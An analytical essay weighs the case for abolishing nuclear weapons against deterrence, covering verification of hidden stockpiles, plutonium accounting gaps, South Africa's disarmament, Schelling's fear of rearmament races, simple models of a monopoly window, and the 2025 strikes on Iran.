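The two probabilities are just as uncertain. Let *w* be 2 per cent, or one additional major war every fifty years. In the original example, these additional wars would kill three million people a year on average. Abolition is clearly worthwhile if it removes a nuclear risk of 1 per cent a year, because it then saves ten million lives a year on average. If the risk is only 0.1 per cent, abolition saves one million and is a disaster. We cannot tell from eighty years of history which of these figures is closer to the truth. We know even less about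 *w*, because nobody has seen a world in which every great power knows how to build nuclear weapons and none has any. Sagan thinks that the ability to rebuild them would deter war, which would make *w* smaller. If Mueller is right, *w* may be close to zero.

A defender of deterrence also can't choose the two probabilities independently. Waltz thought that *w* was large because leaders fear that a war between nuclear states would escalate. If their fear is realistic, there must be some risk of nuclear war. He could answer that such wars don't begin because they would be likely to escalate. That works for wars that leaders choose, but it gives no protection against accidents or misunderstandings.

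The example favours abolition in one way, by comparing it with large arsenals. If Waltz was right that a small force deters as well as a large one, governments could make a nuclear war much less deadly by cutting their arsenals, without making conventional war more likely. The case for abolition would then have to rest on the risk that remained after those cuts. In the table, the move to small arsenals raises the threshold from 0.15*w* to 0.375*w*, though this assumes that the small arsenals could survive a first strike. If they couldn't, each side would have a reason to fire first, and the cuts might make nuclear war more likely.

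## Could hidden weapons be ruled out?

Any comparison between an armed world and a disarmed one assumes that the disarmed states have really disarmed. Critics of abolition doubt that anyone could know this. They argue that the knowledge of how to build a bomb will survive, that a state could hide a few weapons or the material for them, and that suspicion alone would lead every state to cheat.

Brown and Deutch point out that the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons can't be erased. Perkovich and Acton (2009) accept this in *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons*, but reply that governments have still banned some inventions, including CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. So a ban can succeed while the knowledge survives. But a company that secretly makes CFCs can't use them to threaten a government, and cheating on a nuclear ban could do far more harm.

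The claim about hiding is also hard to dispute. Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, pointed out that enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezer compartment of his refrigerator, or could be hidden at the bottom of a well, where the water would block its radiation from detectors. He expected any "responsible" government to keep some material for a crisis or a war, and to assume other governments were doing the same.

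Waltz went furthest, predicting in The National Interest that any nuclear country with sensible leaders would cheat on an agreement to eliminate nuclear weapons. He argued that nobody could police a ban because warheads are small enough to move in a van or a boat. Some governments would be tempted to cheat, and that possibility would give all of them a strong incentive to do the same.

### What is a secret arsenal worth?

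Waltz's conclusion doesn't follow from the fact that warheads are easy to hide. A government that suspects its rival of keeping ten bombs has a reason to keep ten of its own only if they would be useful to it.

Suppose the government thinks there is a probability *p* that its rival has kept a few weapons. Let *A* be the harm it would avoid in that case by having a few itself. Let *q* be the chance that inspectors catch it cheating, and *C* the cost of being caught. If it wants the weapons only for protection, it should cheat when *pA* is greater than *qC*. With *p* at 10 per cent and *q* at 20 per cent, *A* has to be more than twice *C*. More suspicion makes cheating more attractive, but if a small secret arsenal gives little protection, even a very suspicious government has no good reason to keep one. (A government that wants a monopoly in order to bully its neighbours may cheat even if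 it trusts them completely.)

Suspicion does not always lead to cheating. In 1972 the superpowers signed a treaty banning biological weapons, but the Soviet Union secretly kept a huge programme. The United States publicly voiced its suspicions from 1980, after an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk, but did not rebuild its own biological arsenal. It had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack, so germ weapons would have added little. A state that had given up its nuclear weapons would have nothing stronger to fall back on, which makes *A* larger and the precedent less reassuring.

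Waltz could get the missing premise from his faith in small forces that can survive an attack, since a hidden force is very hard to attack. But this undercuts his warning about a third world war. If every government cheated, or suspected the others of cheating, anyone planning a major war would have to consider the possibility of nuclear retaliation, which Waltz says is enough to deter. He might answer that a vague suspicion deters less than a submarine everyone knows about. That is probably true, but it would mean that the possibility of retaliation is not always enough to deter.

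### Accounting for the material

Inspectors could most easily check the weapons that a state admits to having. Perkovich and Acton describe a scheme in which inspectors tag and seal the warhead containers, follow them to a dismantling plant, monitor its exits and put the recovered material under safeguards. Because warhead designs are secret, a detector would show the inspectors only a green or a red light. It might check, for example, that a container held at least a certain amount of plutonium, but a state could then remove a little plutonium from each warhead and still get a green light. When Perkovich and Acton wrote, no state had tried the whole procedure on even one warhead, but they thought the remaining problems could probably be solved.

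A state that wanted to cheat would leave some warheads off its declaration. To catch it, inspectors would have to work out how much bomb material the state had ever made and compare that with what it could show them.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in processing (quoted in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies). It sets this at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Experienced designers can build a bomb with less, and the Nagasaki bomb used about 6 kg of plutonium. If a state has produced 100 tonnes of plutonium and inspectors can account for it to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is one tonne, or 125 significant quantities.

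The real uncertainties are larger than 1 per cent. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944–2009* (2012), the American government produced or acquired 111.7 tonnes of plutonium in those years and recorded the removal of 14.0 tonnes, mostly as waste or in nuclear explosions. After a small adjustment it should have had 97.8 tonnes, but it had 95.4. The missing 2.4 tonnes come to 300 significant quantities. Perkovich and Acton give figures from earlier American and British audits, which can be converted in the same way:

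| Audit | Tonnes expected from records | Tonnes found | Difference in significant quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| US plutonium, 2009 | 97.8 | 95.4 | 300 missing |
| US plutonium, 1994 | 102.3 | 99.5 | 350 missing |
| US uranium-235, 1996 | 623.5 | 620.3 | 128 missing |
| UK plutonium, 1999 | 3.22 | 3.51 | 36 surplus |

These gaps can arise without anyone hiding material. The U.S. Department of Energy blames poor measurements before 1970 and thinks that much of the missing plutonium went into waste that its sites recorded inaccurately. The gap shrank by 0.4 tonnes after 1994 because workers recovered plutonium while clearing out Rocky Flats and Hanford. The department now estimates that its waste contains 9.7 tonnes of plutonium, 1.9 tonnes more than its books record as discarded. That difference would explain most of what is still missing.

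But waste is hard to measure too. In *Plutonium Wastes from the US Nuclear Weapons Complex*, the Institute for Policy Studies made a preliminary estimate that the weapons plants had discarded 12.7 tonnes of plutonium by 2009. If that is right, the waste more than accounts for the missing plutonium, and the plants must have made more than their records show. The British surplus raises the same worry, because a government that finds more plutonium than its books record could hide the extra without altering any documents.

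Foreign inspectors could check less than the governments' own auditors. They could not measure the 3.4 tonnes of plutonium that the United States used in war and in tests, and secrecy rules would keep them from weighing warhead cores or naval reactor fuel. Perkovich and Acton report that Russia's only comprehensive plutonium accounts are believed to be financial records of transfers between two ministries. A former senior Chinese nuclear official told one of them that the uncertainty in the American and Russian inventories exceeded all the material China had ever produced. Scientists can estimate a graphite reactor's past production from trace isotopes in the graphite, but such methods are much less accurate for enrichment plants, which made most of the world's bomb material.

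### How inspectors checked South Africa

South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. It had six finished bombs and part of a seventh. Stumpf (1995), who chaired the committee that oversaw the dismantling, says the work began in July 1990 and was essentially complete a year later. South Africa then joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the first IAEA team arrived in November 1991.

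The inspectors had to work out how much highly enriched uranium a pilot plant had made since the 1970s. Enrichment concentrates uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs, without creating any more of it. The amount in the natural uranium that went into the plant should therefore equal the total in the enriched uranium, the depleted uranium and any gas that escaped. Most of the uranium-235 had ended up in more than 270 cylinders of depleted uranium, which the operators thought almost worthless and had never analysed accurately. If the cylinders held, say, ten times as much uranium-235 as the bomb material did, a 1 per cent error in measuring it would equal 10 per cent of the uranium-235 in the bomb material. The plant had also lost a large amount of gas in an accident in 1979. The inspectors spent 21 months comparing the plant's operating records with its declared output.

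Perkovich and Acton report that in September 1993 the IAEA found it "reasonable to conclude" that the plant's uranium-235 balance was consistent with what had gone in, given the usual uncertainties in such data. This fell far short of proving that South Africa had kept nothing.

Checking what had happened to the bombs was harder still. Kelley (2023), who took part in the inspections, says in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that the agency's accountants could deal with the uranium, but that tracing the history of the weapons was beyond its normal abilities, especially since South Africa had already destroyed most of the hardware and records. A few people had to reconstruct that history from visits and interviews. His first lesson for future disarmament is to destroy no evidence until someone has analysed it thoroughly.

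Perkovich and Acton conclude that other countries believed South Africa mainly because it was so open. It offered inspectors access to its sites, records and staff, and invited them to visit "anywhere, any time, any place", within reason. But it did not admit to having had nuclear weapons until March 1993, sixteen months after the first inspectors arrived, and von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, three of the agency's safeguards officials, wrote that the announcement complicated their task. South Africa also had little reason to cheat, because the Cuban troops it had feared were leaving Angola and its government wanted to end the country's isolation. Russia or Pakistan might not be believed even if they were equally open.

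Iraq shows that suspicion can remain after a good inspection. The United States invaded in 2003 even though, according to Kelley, Iraq was by then cooperating extensively and the IAEA could thoroughly document that the country had no nuclear programme of any kind.

### How much cheating would matter?

Perkovich and Acton question whether verification has to find every gram. When the United States and the Soviet Union banned intermediate-range missiles in 1987, the American negotiator Paul Nitze told the Senate that inspectors had to be able to detect cheating on a militarily significant scale. For the Soviet SS-20, the Americans set that threshold at about 50 missiles. Fifty SS-20s could have carried 150 warheads, about half of France's arsenal in 2008, but they would have mattered little while each superpower had thousands of other weapons.

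Jerome Wiesner, John F. Kennedy's science adviser, argued in 1961 that inspections would have to become stricter as states approached zero, because an ever smaller hidden force would be enough to upset the balance. This is a serious problem for abolitionists, since a realistic inspection system might rule out 150 hidden warheads but could not rule out five.

Allan Krass, an American arms-control expert, replied that Wiesner had assumed states would distrust each other as much at the end of disarmament as at the beginning. Years of clean inspections might convince them that their rivals meant to comply. Steve Fetter, another arms-control expert, suggested that inspections might need to be strictest at around 100 warheads, after which states might be confident enough to give up the rest. Washington and Moscow made their missile treaty permanent but put time limits on its inspections, which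 Perkovich and Acton cite as evidence that confidence can grow in this way.

Later events weakened that example. The inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that the treaty banned, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States withdrew. Clean inspections are evidence of what a government has done so far, but a later government may have different aims. Krass is right that trust can grow during disarmament, but a state that gives up all its weapons needs that trust to continue afterward.

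### Keeping the secret

Schelling's plutonium in a freezer would still have to be made into a weapon. Perkovich and Acton quote the physicist Richard Garwin, who thought that a state with a covert stockpile would have to keep records, tell a limited number of people, guard and maintain the weapons, and be able to bring them out and attach them to missiles or aircraft. Many modern warheads also use tritium, a gas that has to be replenished because half of it decays in about twelve years. A careful cheat might avoid that problem by building simple uranium bombs like South Africa's, but it would still need people who knew where they were and how to use them.

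Each of those people might talk. If 100 people know about a stockpile and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of informing in any year, the chance that at least one informs within ten years is about 63 per cent. With twenty people, it is about 18 per cent. Schelling thought that only the fear of a whistle-blower could put a secret stockpile in doubt. On these invented numbers, that fear is substantial for a working arsenal and smaller for a few kilograms of metal.

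Abolitionists have proposed laws that would require citizens to report violations and offer rewards and asylum to those who did. Perkovich and Acton found that this idea divided their reviewers more sharply than almost anything else in the study. Sceptics said that a dictatorship could staff a secret programme with loyal people and terrify the rest, and pointed to the Soviet biological weapons programme. Supporters said that an insider had eventually exposed it. Both are right, but the insider defected in 1989, seventeen years after the treaty banning biological weapons was signed, and a state could use a hidden nuclear arsenal much sooner than that.

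Inspectors must also be able to act on a tip. Members of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, but none did in the convention's first eleven years. In 1993, North Korea refused the IAEA's demand for a special inspection. Perkovich and Acton suggest that the inspectorate might be entitled to presume guilt after a refusal. That would help, though governments also have innocent reasons to keep foreigners out of their military bases.

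Missiles and bombers are much easier to find than warheads, because they are large and crews have to train with them. But this helps inspectors only if the treaty bans missiles and bombers too. A 2007 survey counted 32 states with ballistic missiles, which can also carry conventional explosives, and few of those states would give them up. A cheating state could train openly for conventional war and hide only its warheads.

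### What could ten hidden bombs achieve?

Analysts disagree about whether a small hidden cache would pose an unacceptable threat. Perkovich and Acton cite James Leonard, Martin Kaplan and Benjamin Sanders for the view that it would not, and the political scientist Charles Glaser for the opposite view. Perkovich and Acton do not take a side, because they think what matters is what governments believe.

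Ten hidden bombs would arguably achieve little, because they bring no influence while they stay secret. To threaten anyone, the owner has to reveal them, which proves that it broke the treaty. Stronger states could then blockade it, attack its forces with conventional weapons and start rebuilding their own bombs. Ten bombs could kill millions of people, but they could not defeat and occupy a country the size of the United States or China.

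But the owner may not want to occupy anything so large. It could seize a neighbour's province and threaten to bomb the capital of anyone who intervened. Today an American president could answer with a nuclear threat, but in a disarmed world he would have only conventional forces, which can't destroy bombs they can't find. Many governments would decide not to risk a city for the province. The bombs would be even more useful to a ruler who mainly fears invasion, since he would only have to persuade others to leave him alone. Other rulers will have noticed that Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's unfinished nuclear programme in 2003 and lost power in 2011 to rebels with NATO air support.

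A hidden arsenal is therefore much more valuable to weak states with powerful enemies than to a country like the United States, which could rely on its conventional forces for most purposes. This is a reason to think that only some states would cheat, rather than all of them as Waltz claimed, though Schelling's responsible government might still keep some plutonium in case of a major war.

The objection does rule out a treaty whose members insist on certainty that nobody has kept a bomb. Whether governments could instead accept a treaty that tolerates some undetected cheating depends on how useful they think a few bombs would be and what they expect to happen to a state that reveals them.

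Abolitionists still have to explain why states should go to zero when the same uncertainty about hidden weapons is much less dangerous if they keep small forces. Ten hidden warheads would change almost nothing between two rivals that keep 300 each, but would give one side a nuclear monopoly if both had promised to keep none. Perkovich and Acton themselves think the nuclear states would probably prefer to stop at small forces. To persuade them to go further, abolitionists would have to show that a hidden monopoly could not be used to achieve anything. They usually argue that its victims could rebuild their own weapons in time.

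## Schelling: would a disarmed world race to rearm?

Thomas Schelling thought the danger in a disarmed world was the ability to rebuild nuclear weapons. If several rivals can rebuild them and each is afraid of finishing second, a serious crisis gives all of them a reason to start, even if none of them has cheated.

### What it means to have the bomb

In 1976, two years after India exploded a nuclear device that it called peaceful, Schelling wrote an article asking whether India had the bomb. He returned to the question in his 2009 essay. He argued that people who asked it wanted to know whether India had the experts, laboratories and equipment to make a bomb if it decided to, and did not much care whether an assembled weapon was sitting in a storeroom. He compared this to asking whether Switzerland has an army, and answered that it doesn't really have one but could have one tomorrow if it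 decided today.

A useful answer is therefore a timetable showing how many weapons, and of what size, a government could have ready by each date. The United States took about five years to build two weapons. Schelling guessed that India might now need a few weeks or less, depending on how ready it kept its people and supplies. Under nuclear zero, every country would start with no weapons, but the number it could have a month or a year later may still be large.

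A treaty could try to lower those later figures by limiting the mobilization base, the people, materials, plants and delivery systems a disarmed state could use to rebuild weapons. Schelling did not think a treaty could remove the base, since the United States had none in 1940 and built one. He was also unsure whether a smaller base would be safer. To find out, someone would have to work through how wars might begin and unfold in a disarmed world, and he had not seen anyone do it.

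Schelling worried most about a major war. No country had nuclear weapons in 1939, yet one of the countries that fought in the Second World War invented, built and used them within six years. Countries in a disarmed world would not have to invent them again. According to a 2018 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the incentive to rearm would also be much greater than it was then, when few people understood what the weapons could do. The article raises the question of how countries could convince one another that they would accept defeat in a major war rather than rebuild the bomb.

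If war broke out or seemed likely, each government would have to consider that the others might already be rebuilding nuclear weapons, and that waiting for proof would lose it time it couldn't recover. So it would start too, secretly or openly, giving its rivals more reason to do the same. Schelling imagined several things the first to finish might do. It might bomb its enemy's mobilization base and demand surrender while its own stockpile grew. It might threaten a nuclear attack unless the enemy stopped work and let in inspectors or saboteurs to search for what remained. Or it might try to kill the enemy's leaders. He pointed out that the government would be acting in self-defence in each case.

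Schelling concluded that the former nuclear powers would keep "hair-trigger mobilization plans", with lists of targets, practice drills and secure emergency communications, and that "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis".

Schelling had described a similar trap in his book *Arms and Influence*. The blog post *The worst military confrontation* (Isegoria, 2026) reproduces his account of the summer of 1914, when railways and army reserves made mobilization hard and dangerous to stop once it had begun. A country that paused while its neighbour continued would have been caught half ready. A government that had begun rebuilding its weapons would face the same problem, but over weeks or months instead of days.

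### How certain was he?

Much of Schelling's 2009 essay consists of questions, such as whether a government would lose a war without resorting to nuclear weapons, and he said he hoped for favourable answers. In the summary, however, he expressed no such doubt and wrote that whoever gets the first few weapons "will coerce or preempt".

Some of his own evidence weakens the case for that. He listed the wars since 1945 in which one side had nuclear weapons, including Vietnam and the Soviet war in Afghanistan, and credited a powerful taboo with preventing their use. The United States and the Soviet Union both accepted failure in those wars without using the bomb. But neither was fighting for its survival, as a government that had just rebuilt its weapons in the middle of a world war might be.

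There has also been one real nuclear monopoly, in the four years after 1945, when only the United States had the bomb. It did not attack the Soviet programme. The monopoly gave Washington little power over Moscow, since Stalin still blockaded West Berlin in 1948. The Americans had few bombs at first, knew little about where the Soviet plants were, and expected the monopoly to last longer than it did. They did use the bomb against Japan, with which they were already at war, three weeks after first testing it. Schelling's prediction therefore looks much stronger for a race during a major war than for one that begins in a tense peace, and "every crisis" is probably an overstatement.

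### An earlier and more hopeful version

Schelling had been thinking about this problem for almost fifty years. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, Schelling (1960) wrote that people thinking about arms control had recently begun to treat deterrence as central to security policy and to look for ways to improve it. He applied this approach to the extreme case in "The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament", published in *Foreign Affairs* in April 1962.

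Disarmed states could still rearm, Schelling argued, so deterrence would continue in another form. Their safety would depend on how much a state gained by starting first. If a lead of a few weeks decided the outcome, nervous governments would start early, but if a slow starter could still catch up, they could safely wait. The gain from starting first depends partly on which plants, skills and forces the treaty lets states keep, so negotiators can design disarmament well or badly. Later that year Schuster (1962), a member of an arms control group at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, applied a similar standard, that in a stable balance a violation should lead at worst to an arms race and not to a war.

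By 2009 Schelling was less hopeful, but he still suggested that disarmed rivals in a crisis might negotiate a crash "rearmament agreement". Each would build a minimum deterrent, and the inspectors who had been checking disarmament would check that nobody built more. This would directly address the fear of finishing second. But governments on the edge of war would have to negotiate the agreement within weeks, and whichever was ahead would have little reason to slow down. They could write the terms into the disarmament treaty in advance, although it might be hard to win public support for a treaty that included a schedule for rearming.

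### The monopoly window

How much a head start matters depends first on how long it lasts. The monopoly window is the time when the first state to rearm has weapons and its rival has none. A simple model gives its length.

State A starts rebuilding in secret on day 0 and needs *a* days. State B notices after *d* days and needs *b* days to rebuild. If B notices before A has finished, it starts on day *d*. If not, it starts on day *a*, when A reveals its weapon. B therefore finishes on day min(*d*, *a*) + *b*, where min(*d*, *a*) means the smaller of the two numbers. A finished on day *a*, so the window is

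min(*d*, *a*) + *b* − *a*

or zero if that is negative. With *a* and *b* both at 90 days and *d* at 30, B starts on day 30 and finishes on day 120, so A has a monopoly for 30 days. If B notices nothing until A has finished, the window is 90 days. The table also gives the warning time, which is how long B knows about A's work before A has a weapon.

| Case | A needs (*a*) | B needs (*b*) | B notices after (*d*) | Monopoly window | Warning time |
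|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal speed, early detection | 90 | 90 | 30 | 30 days | 60 days |
| Equal speed, no detection | 90 | 90 | 90 or more | 90 days | none |
| B rebuilds faster | 90 | 60 | 30 | none | 60 days |
| B rebuilds more slowly | 90 | 150 | 30 | 90 days | 60 days |
| Both rebuild very quickly | 10 | 10 | 30 | 10 days | none |
| Both rebuild very slowly | 720 | 720 | 30 | 30 days | 690 days |

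When the two states need equal time and B notices before A has finished, *a* and *b* cancel out and the window equals the detection delay *d*. Slowing rebuilding for both sides then does not shorten the window, but it gives everyone more time to react before anybody has a weapon. B may feel that it has to start rebuilding at once if it has only two months' warning, but with almost two years it can first demand an inspection, go to the Security Council or try to find out whether the alarm was false.

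Very fast rebuilding has the opposite effect, because the window can never be longer than *b*. A state that can rebuild in ten days will face a rival's monopoly for at most ten days, however badly its spies perform. But nobody gets any warning, and states are always ten days from the bomb, which is close to what Schelling feared.

Secrecy may also slow A down. Suppose either state needs 90 days if it works openly, but A needs 180 if it hides the work. If B notices on day 60, A has done only a third of the work. Even if A then stops hiding, it needs another 60 days and finishes on day 120. B starts on day 60 and finishes on day 150, so A's 60 days of secret work give it a lead of only 30 days.

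The model leaves out false alarms. B might mistakenly believe it had detected a programme and start rebuilding, and A would then have a real programme to respond to. If four pairs of hostile states each had a 2 per cent chance of such an alarm every year, the chance of at least one within ten years would be about 55 per cent. Most alarms would presumably end when inspectors visited the suspected site, if the warning time was long enough for a visit.

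### What is a head start worth?

Charles Glaser, whom Schelling cited as one of the few to question the goal of zero, has studied what would make disarmament stable. Besides equal rebuilding times and quick detection, he wants rebuilding to be slow and the means of rebuilding to survive an attack. Both conditions reduce what A can do during its window.

If A can make another bomb every ten days after its first, it will have three during the 30-day window before B has any. At one bomb a month, it will have only one.

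Now suppose B has three plants in known places, and each of A's three bombs has an 80 per cent chance of reaching and destroying its target. A has about a 51 per cent chance of destroying all three plants, and a desperate government might take those odds. But if B has twelve plants, any of which could finish a bomb, at least nine will survive the attack. If A waited to build twelve bombs, at one every ten days, it would not have them until day 200, and B would have its first on day 120. Putting the plants under mountains would have a similar effect. A could still threaten to destroy B's capital, and B might give in. But A would know that B would probably have its own bombs within weeks and would badly want revenge. Glaser thinks a lead is less useful for coercion, though still of some use, when the other side would still be able to rebuild after an attack.

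Dispersal makes verification harder, however, because inspectors have to watch twelve plants instead of three, and a state has more places to cheat. Inspection also reveals the plants' locations to potential attackers. Schelling made this point about proposals to remove warheads from missiles and store them under international supervision. The warheads' locations could not be secret from inspectors, and an enemy could disable the force by hitting the missiles, the warheads or the routes between them. A disarmed state would have the same problem with its standby plants. It could not hide them and also prove that they were idle, though it could protect them by burying them deeply.

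Some abolitionists would add missile defences. In The National Interest, Sagan suggested that rivals could deploy them by agreement, to make a cheat's first few missiles less useful and give its victims time to respond. Glaser thinks this creates another balance to negotiate. If only A has a defence and it can stop ten missiles, B needs eleven to be sure of getting one through. If B builds one every ten days, the extra ten add 100 days to its rebuilding time and lengthen the window from 30 days to 130. If both sides have equally good defences, the delays cancel out. But governments would have to match their defences as well as their plants, and missile defences don't stop bombs delivered by other means.

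An international nuclear force could prevent a state that rearmed from having even a brief nuclear monopoly, because the state would immediately face an existing arsenal. Glaser questions who would give the order to fire. If every major power had a veto, the force would be useless against any of them. Without a veto, each would have to worry that the others might use the force against it, and a state with a strong army might seize the weapons. He thinks that powers able to trust each other with such a force would have little need for it.

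### Latent deterrence

Jonathan Schell, an American journalist, had used the ability to rebuild nuclear weapons as an argument for abolition in his 1984 book *The Abolition*. He proposed that disarmed states deliberately keep that ability. A government tempted to break the treaty would know that its victim could rebuild and retaliate, and this knowledge would deter it as the weapons themselves had. He called the arrangement weaponless deterrence.

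Sagan made a similar argument in 2009, in the same issue of *Daedalus* as Schelling's essay. He accepted that rearmament could be a problem if a war or deep crisis broke out between former nuclear states. But he thought the prospect of rearmament could also add stability, because each state would know that if it rushed to rearm, others might too. In *The National Interest* he called the option to rearm "both reassuring and deterring". It reassures governments by letting them take the last steps to zero without being certain that disarmament will work.

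The reassurance seems sound, since a government that can reverse a decision risks less by making it. The deterrence depends on how long the first state to rearm would be the only one with nuclear weapons. A state that can expect only a 30-day monopoly over a rival with protected plants has little to gain by rearming first, but one that can expect 90 days over a rival with three exposed plants may have a great deal to gain. Sagan recognised this, and wanted monitoring good enough that no state could start to rearm without others noticing.

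Sir Michael Quinlan, formerly the top civil servant in Britain's defence ministry, doubted that leaders would think so far ahead. Sagan quotes his objection that weaponless deterrence relies on "a worldwide and long-sighted wisdom" that it would be imprudent to count on. Sagan answered that leaders need wisdom even more in a world with many nuclear arsenals, and that a failure of wisdom would do less harm in a disarmed one. His reply is good if the alternative to disarmament is many nuclear states, as he believed, but weaker if it is the nine that exist now. Quinlan was also right that the psychology would be different, because a leader today has to fear missiles that can arrive within the hour, while under weaponless deterrence he would have to fear weapons that nobody has built yet, at a moment when he may be hoping for a quick victory.

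Schelling's essay also describes something close to latent deterrence. He wondered whether former nuclear powers would make it known that they would promptly rearm at any sign of another country's rearmament. He added that they might rush to get a weapon to use against the other side's nuclear plants. Country B's threat to rebuild deters country A from starting, but if A starts anyway, or B thinks it has, B begins the race by carrying out its threat. For more on stability without nuclear weapons than Sagan's discussion offered, Schelling referred readers to an essay by Sverre Lodgaard, a Norwegian scholar, in the same issue.

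Stability is usually defined as something close to crisis stability. In *Stability at Low Nuclear Numbers*, Reppy and Kelleher (2017) prefer a broader definition borrowed from economics, in which a relationship is stable if a disturbance sets off reactions that push it back towards balance. Schelling's disarmed world is unstable in this sense, because every reaction to an alarm makes the next alarm worse, whereas Sagan expects governments to foresee this and hold back. Who is right probably depends on how long the first reactions take, and on whether they include any step between doing nothing and starting to build.

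A latent deterrent also needs upkeep. Reppy and Kelleher ask how a nuclear establishment can maintain morale and competence once its main mission has become marginal. The United States has struggled with this even though it still has its weapons. For some time its missile bases shared a single wrench of a type needed to service their missiles, and sent it between bases by courier. If countries' laboratories decline at different speeds, rebuilding times that were equal when the treaty was signed may differ widely twenty years later. Governments might not know this until they tried to rebuild. A government that suspected its own laboratories had fallen behind would have a reason to start rebuilding early.

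### Bollfrass's answer to Schelling

Alex Bollfrass, a researcher at the Stimson Center in Washington, replied to Schelling within months in *Freezer Burn, Part II* (2009). He argued that Schelling greatly overrated a handful of bombs, which couldn't do much to an army. Drawing on Ward Wilson's work, he wrote that nuclear weapons are good at destroying cities, but that destroying cities has never won a war. In the American Civil War, General Sherman burned Atlanta and the Union captured Richmond, the Confederate capital, but the fighting ended only when the Confederate armies were surrounded and faced certain defeat.

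But the first possibility Schelling raised for the first few bombs was an attack on the enemy's mobilization base, which might consist of a few buildings. He did not say the bombs would be aimed at armies or mainly at cities. If A destroys those few buildings, it prolongs its monopoly by months or years and can keep making bombs. Bollfrass's argument is much stronger when the enemy has many protected plants.

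He also argued that the great powers would disarm only after they had accepted his view of nuclear weapons, set up a system of swift conventional punishment for violators, and settled their worst disputes. They would then be much less likely to rush to rearm. This is probably true of the governments that sign the treaty, but Schelling was worried about their successors. He asked what would happen if a political party somewhere campaigned to leave the treaty.

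Bollfrass's stronger argument was that a government with a plan to rearm would still weigh the risks before carrying it out. Schelling showed that fear would give governments a reason to start rearming, but they would also have reasons not to, since they could provoke the race they feared, lose their allies or be attacked. Which reasons are stronger depends on the crisis. Hardly any government would start rearming over a trade dispute, but most would at least consider it if they were losing a war.

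Sagan expects punishment of a violator to be more dependable in a disarmed world than it is today. Governments with large arsenals can be complacent about a new nuclear state because they trust their own weapons to deter it, but disarmed powers would all have reason to be afraid. Sagan credits this argument to Glaser, who thinks disarmament would be a mistake on balance. The argument is persuasive when a small violator faces united great powers. But if the violator is the United States or China, conventional punishment would mean a war between great powers, and Schelling expected such a war to start a race to rearm.

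### Bombing a mobilization base

Iran provides some evidence of what happens when a state's enemies attack its ability to build the bomb. In June 2025 Israel bombed the enrichment plant at Natanz and facilities at Isfahan, and killed nuclear scientists. The United States joined on 22 June, dropping its heaviest bunker-busting bombs on Natanz and on Fordow, an enrichment plant under a mountain, and firing cruise missiles at Isfahan.

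The attacks severely damaged the enrichment plants, but in the months that followed, inspectors could not verify where Iran's enriched uranium was. The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent when the attacks began. That contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, or roughly ten significant quantities, although Iran would normally enrich it further before making a weapon. Early American estimates of the delay to Iran's programme ranged from a few months to two years.

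The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in 2026. NTI's *Three Strikes* (2026) lists US-Israeli strikes on Iran and Iran's failure to comply with its safeguards obligations as part of the background to that year's unsuccessful Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference. The renewed attacks suggest that the first campaign did not resolve the dispute over Iran's nuclear program, although the attackers may also have had other aims.

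These attacks count against the more confident claims for latent deterrence. Reppy and Kelleher cite the political scientist Anne Harrington, who argued in 2016 that Iran had used its nuclear programme to deter military intervention without producing a bomb. If so, the effect did not last. By 2025 Iran was closer to a weapon than it had been in 2016, and Israel gave that progress as its reason for attacking. Being close to a bomb may deter an enemy or prompt it to attack before the bomb is built.

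Schelling's attacker could also strike before it had a nuclear weapon. In the example with a 30-day window, suppose B notices A's work on day 30, bombs A's plants with conventional weapons, and starts rebuilding its own arsenal the same day. If the bombing delays A by 60 days, B finishes on day 120 and A on day 150, so B gets the monopoly instead. A would foresee this and might attack B's plants before starting its own programme. This is why Glaser wants disarmament to include limits on conventional forces that could threaten the means of rebuilding.

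What happened to Iran's uranium is somewhat reassuring, however. The attackers controlled the air and had the heaviest conventional bombs in existence, but they still could not be sure they had destroyed the material. A government considering a disarming strike on a larger, better-prepared country would have to expect that something would survive.

Iran is an imperfect test because the two sides were so unequal. Both attackers had powerful air forces, and both had nuclear weapons (almost certainly, in Israel's case). Iran had never built a bomb and would have been far behind even if it had raced to finish one. The United States and China could each do enormous damage to the other with conventional weapons alone, and each has decades of experience making warheads. That might make both more reluctant to strike first, but it would also make the consequences much worse if one did.

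### Compared with what?

A disarmed world could be dangerous without being more dangerous than the present one. American and Russian missiles can cross between continents in about half an hour, and a president warned of an attack might have only minutes to decide how to respond. In November 1979 a training tape made American warning computers display a large Soviet attack, and officers had to establish very quickly that it was not real. A comparable mistake in a disarmed world might be misreading a satellite picture of unusual lorries outside a closed plant. Even a fast rearmament race between equals would leave days or weeks to check.

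In 2009 Schelling saw no sign of an arms race among the nuclear powers, which had spent decades learning how to make their forces hard to destroy. He did not want to give up this "nuclear quiet", which is harder to rely on now that New START is gone and usable stockpiles are growing again. His conclusion that the armed world is better depends partly on that quiet, though his account of the disarmed world does not.

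Suppose that a serious crisis between today's powers has a 1 per cent chance of ending in a nuclear war that kills 500 million people. The expected toll is 5 million per crisis. Suppose also that in a disarmed world, a quarter of such crises start a race to rearm and a fifth of those races end with someone using the bomb. The chance of nuclear use is then 5 per cent per crisis, five times as high. If the war ends after a few bombs have killed 20 million people, the expected toll is 1 million. If it continues until both sides have rebuilt large arsenals, and 200 million people die, the expected toll is 10 million. On these invented figures, the expected toll depends less on whether there is a race than on whether the war stops soon after the first bombs.

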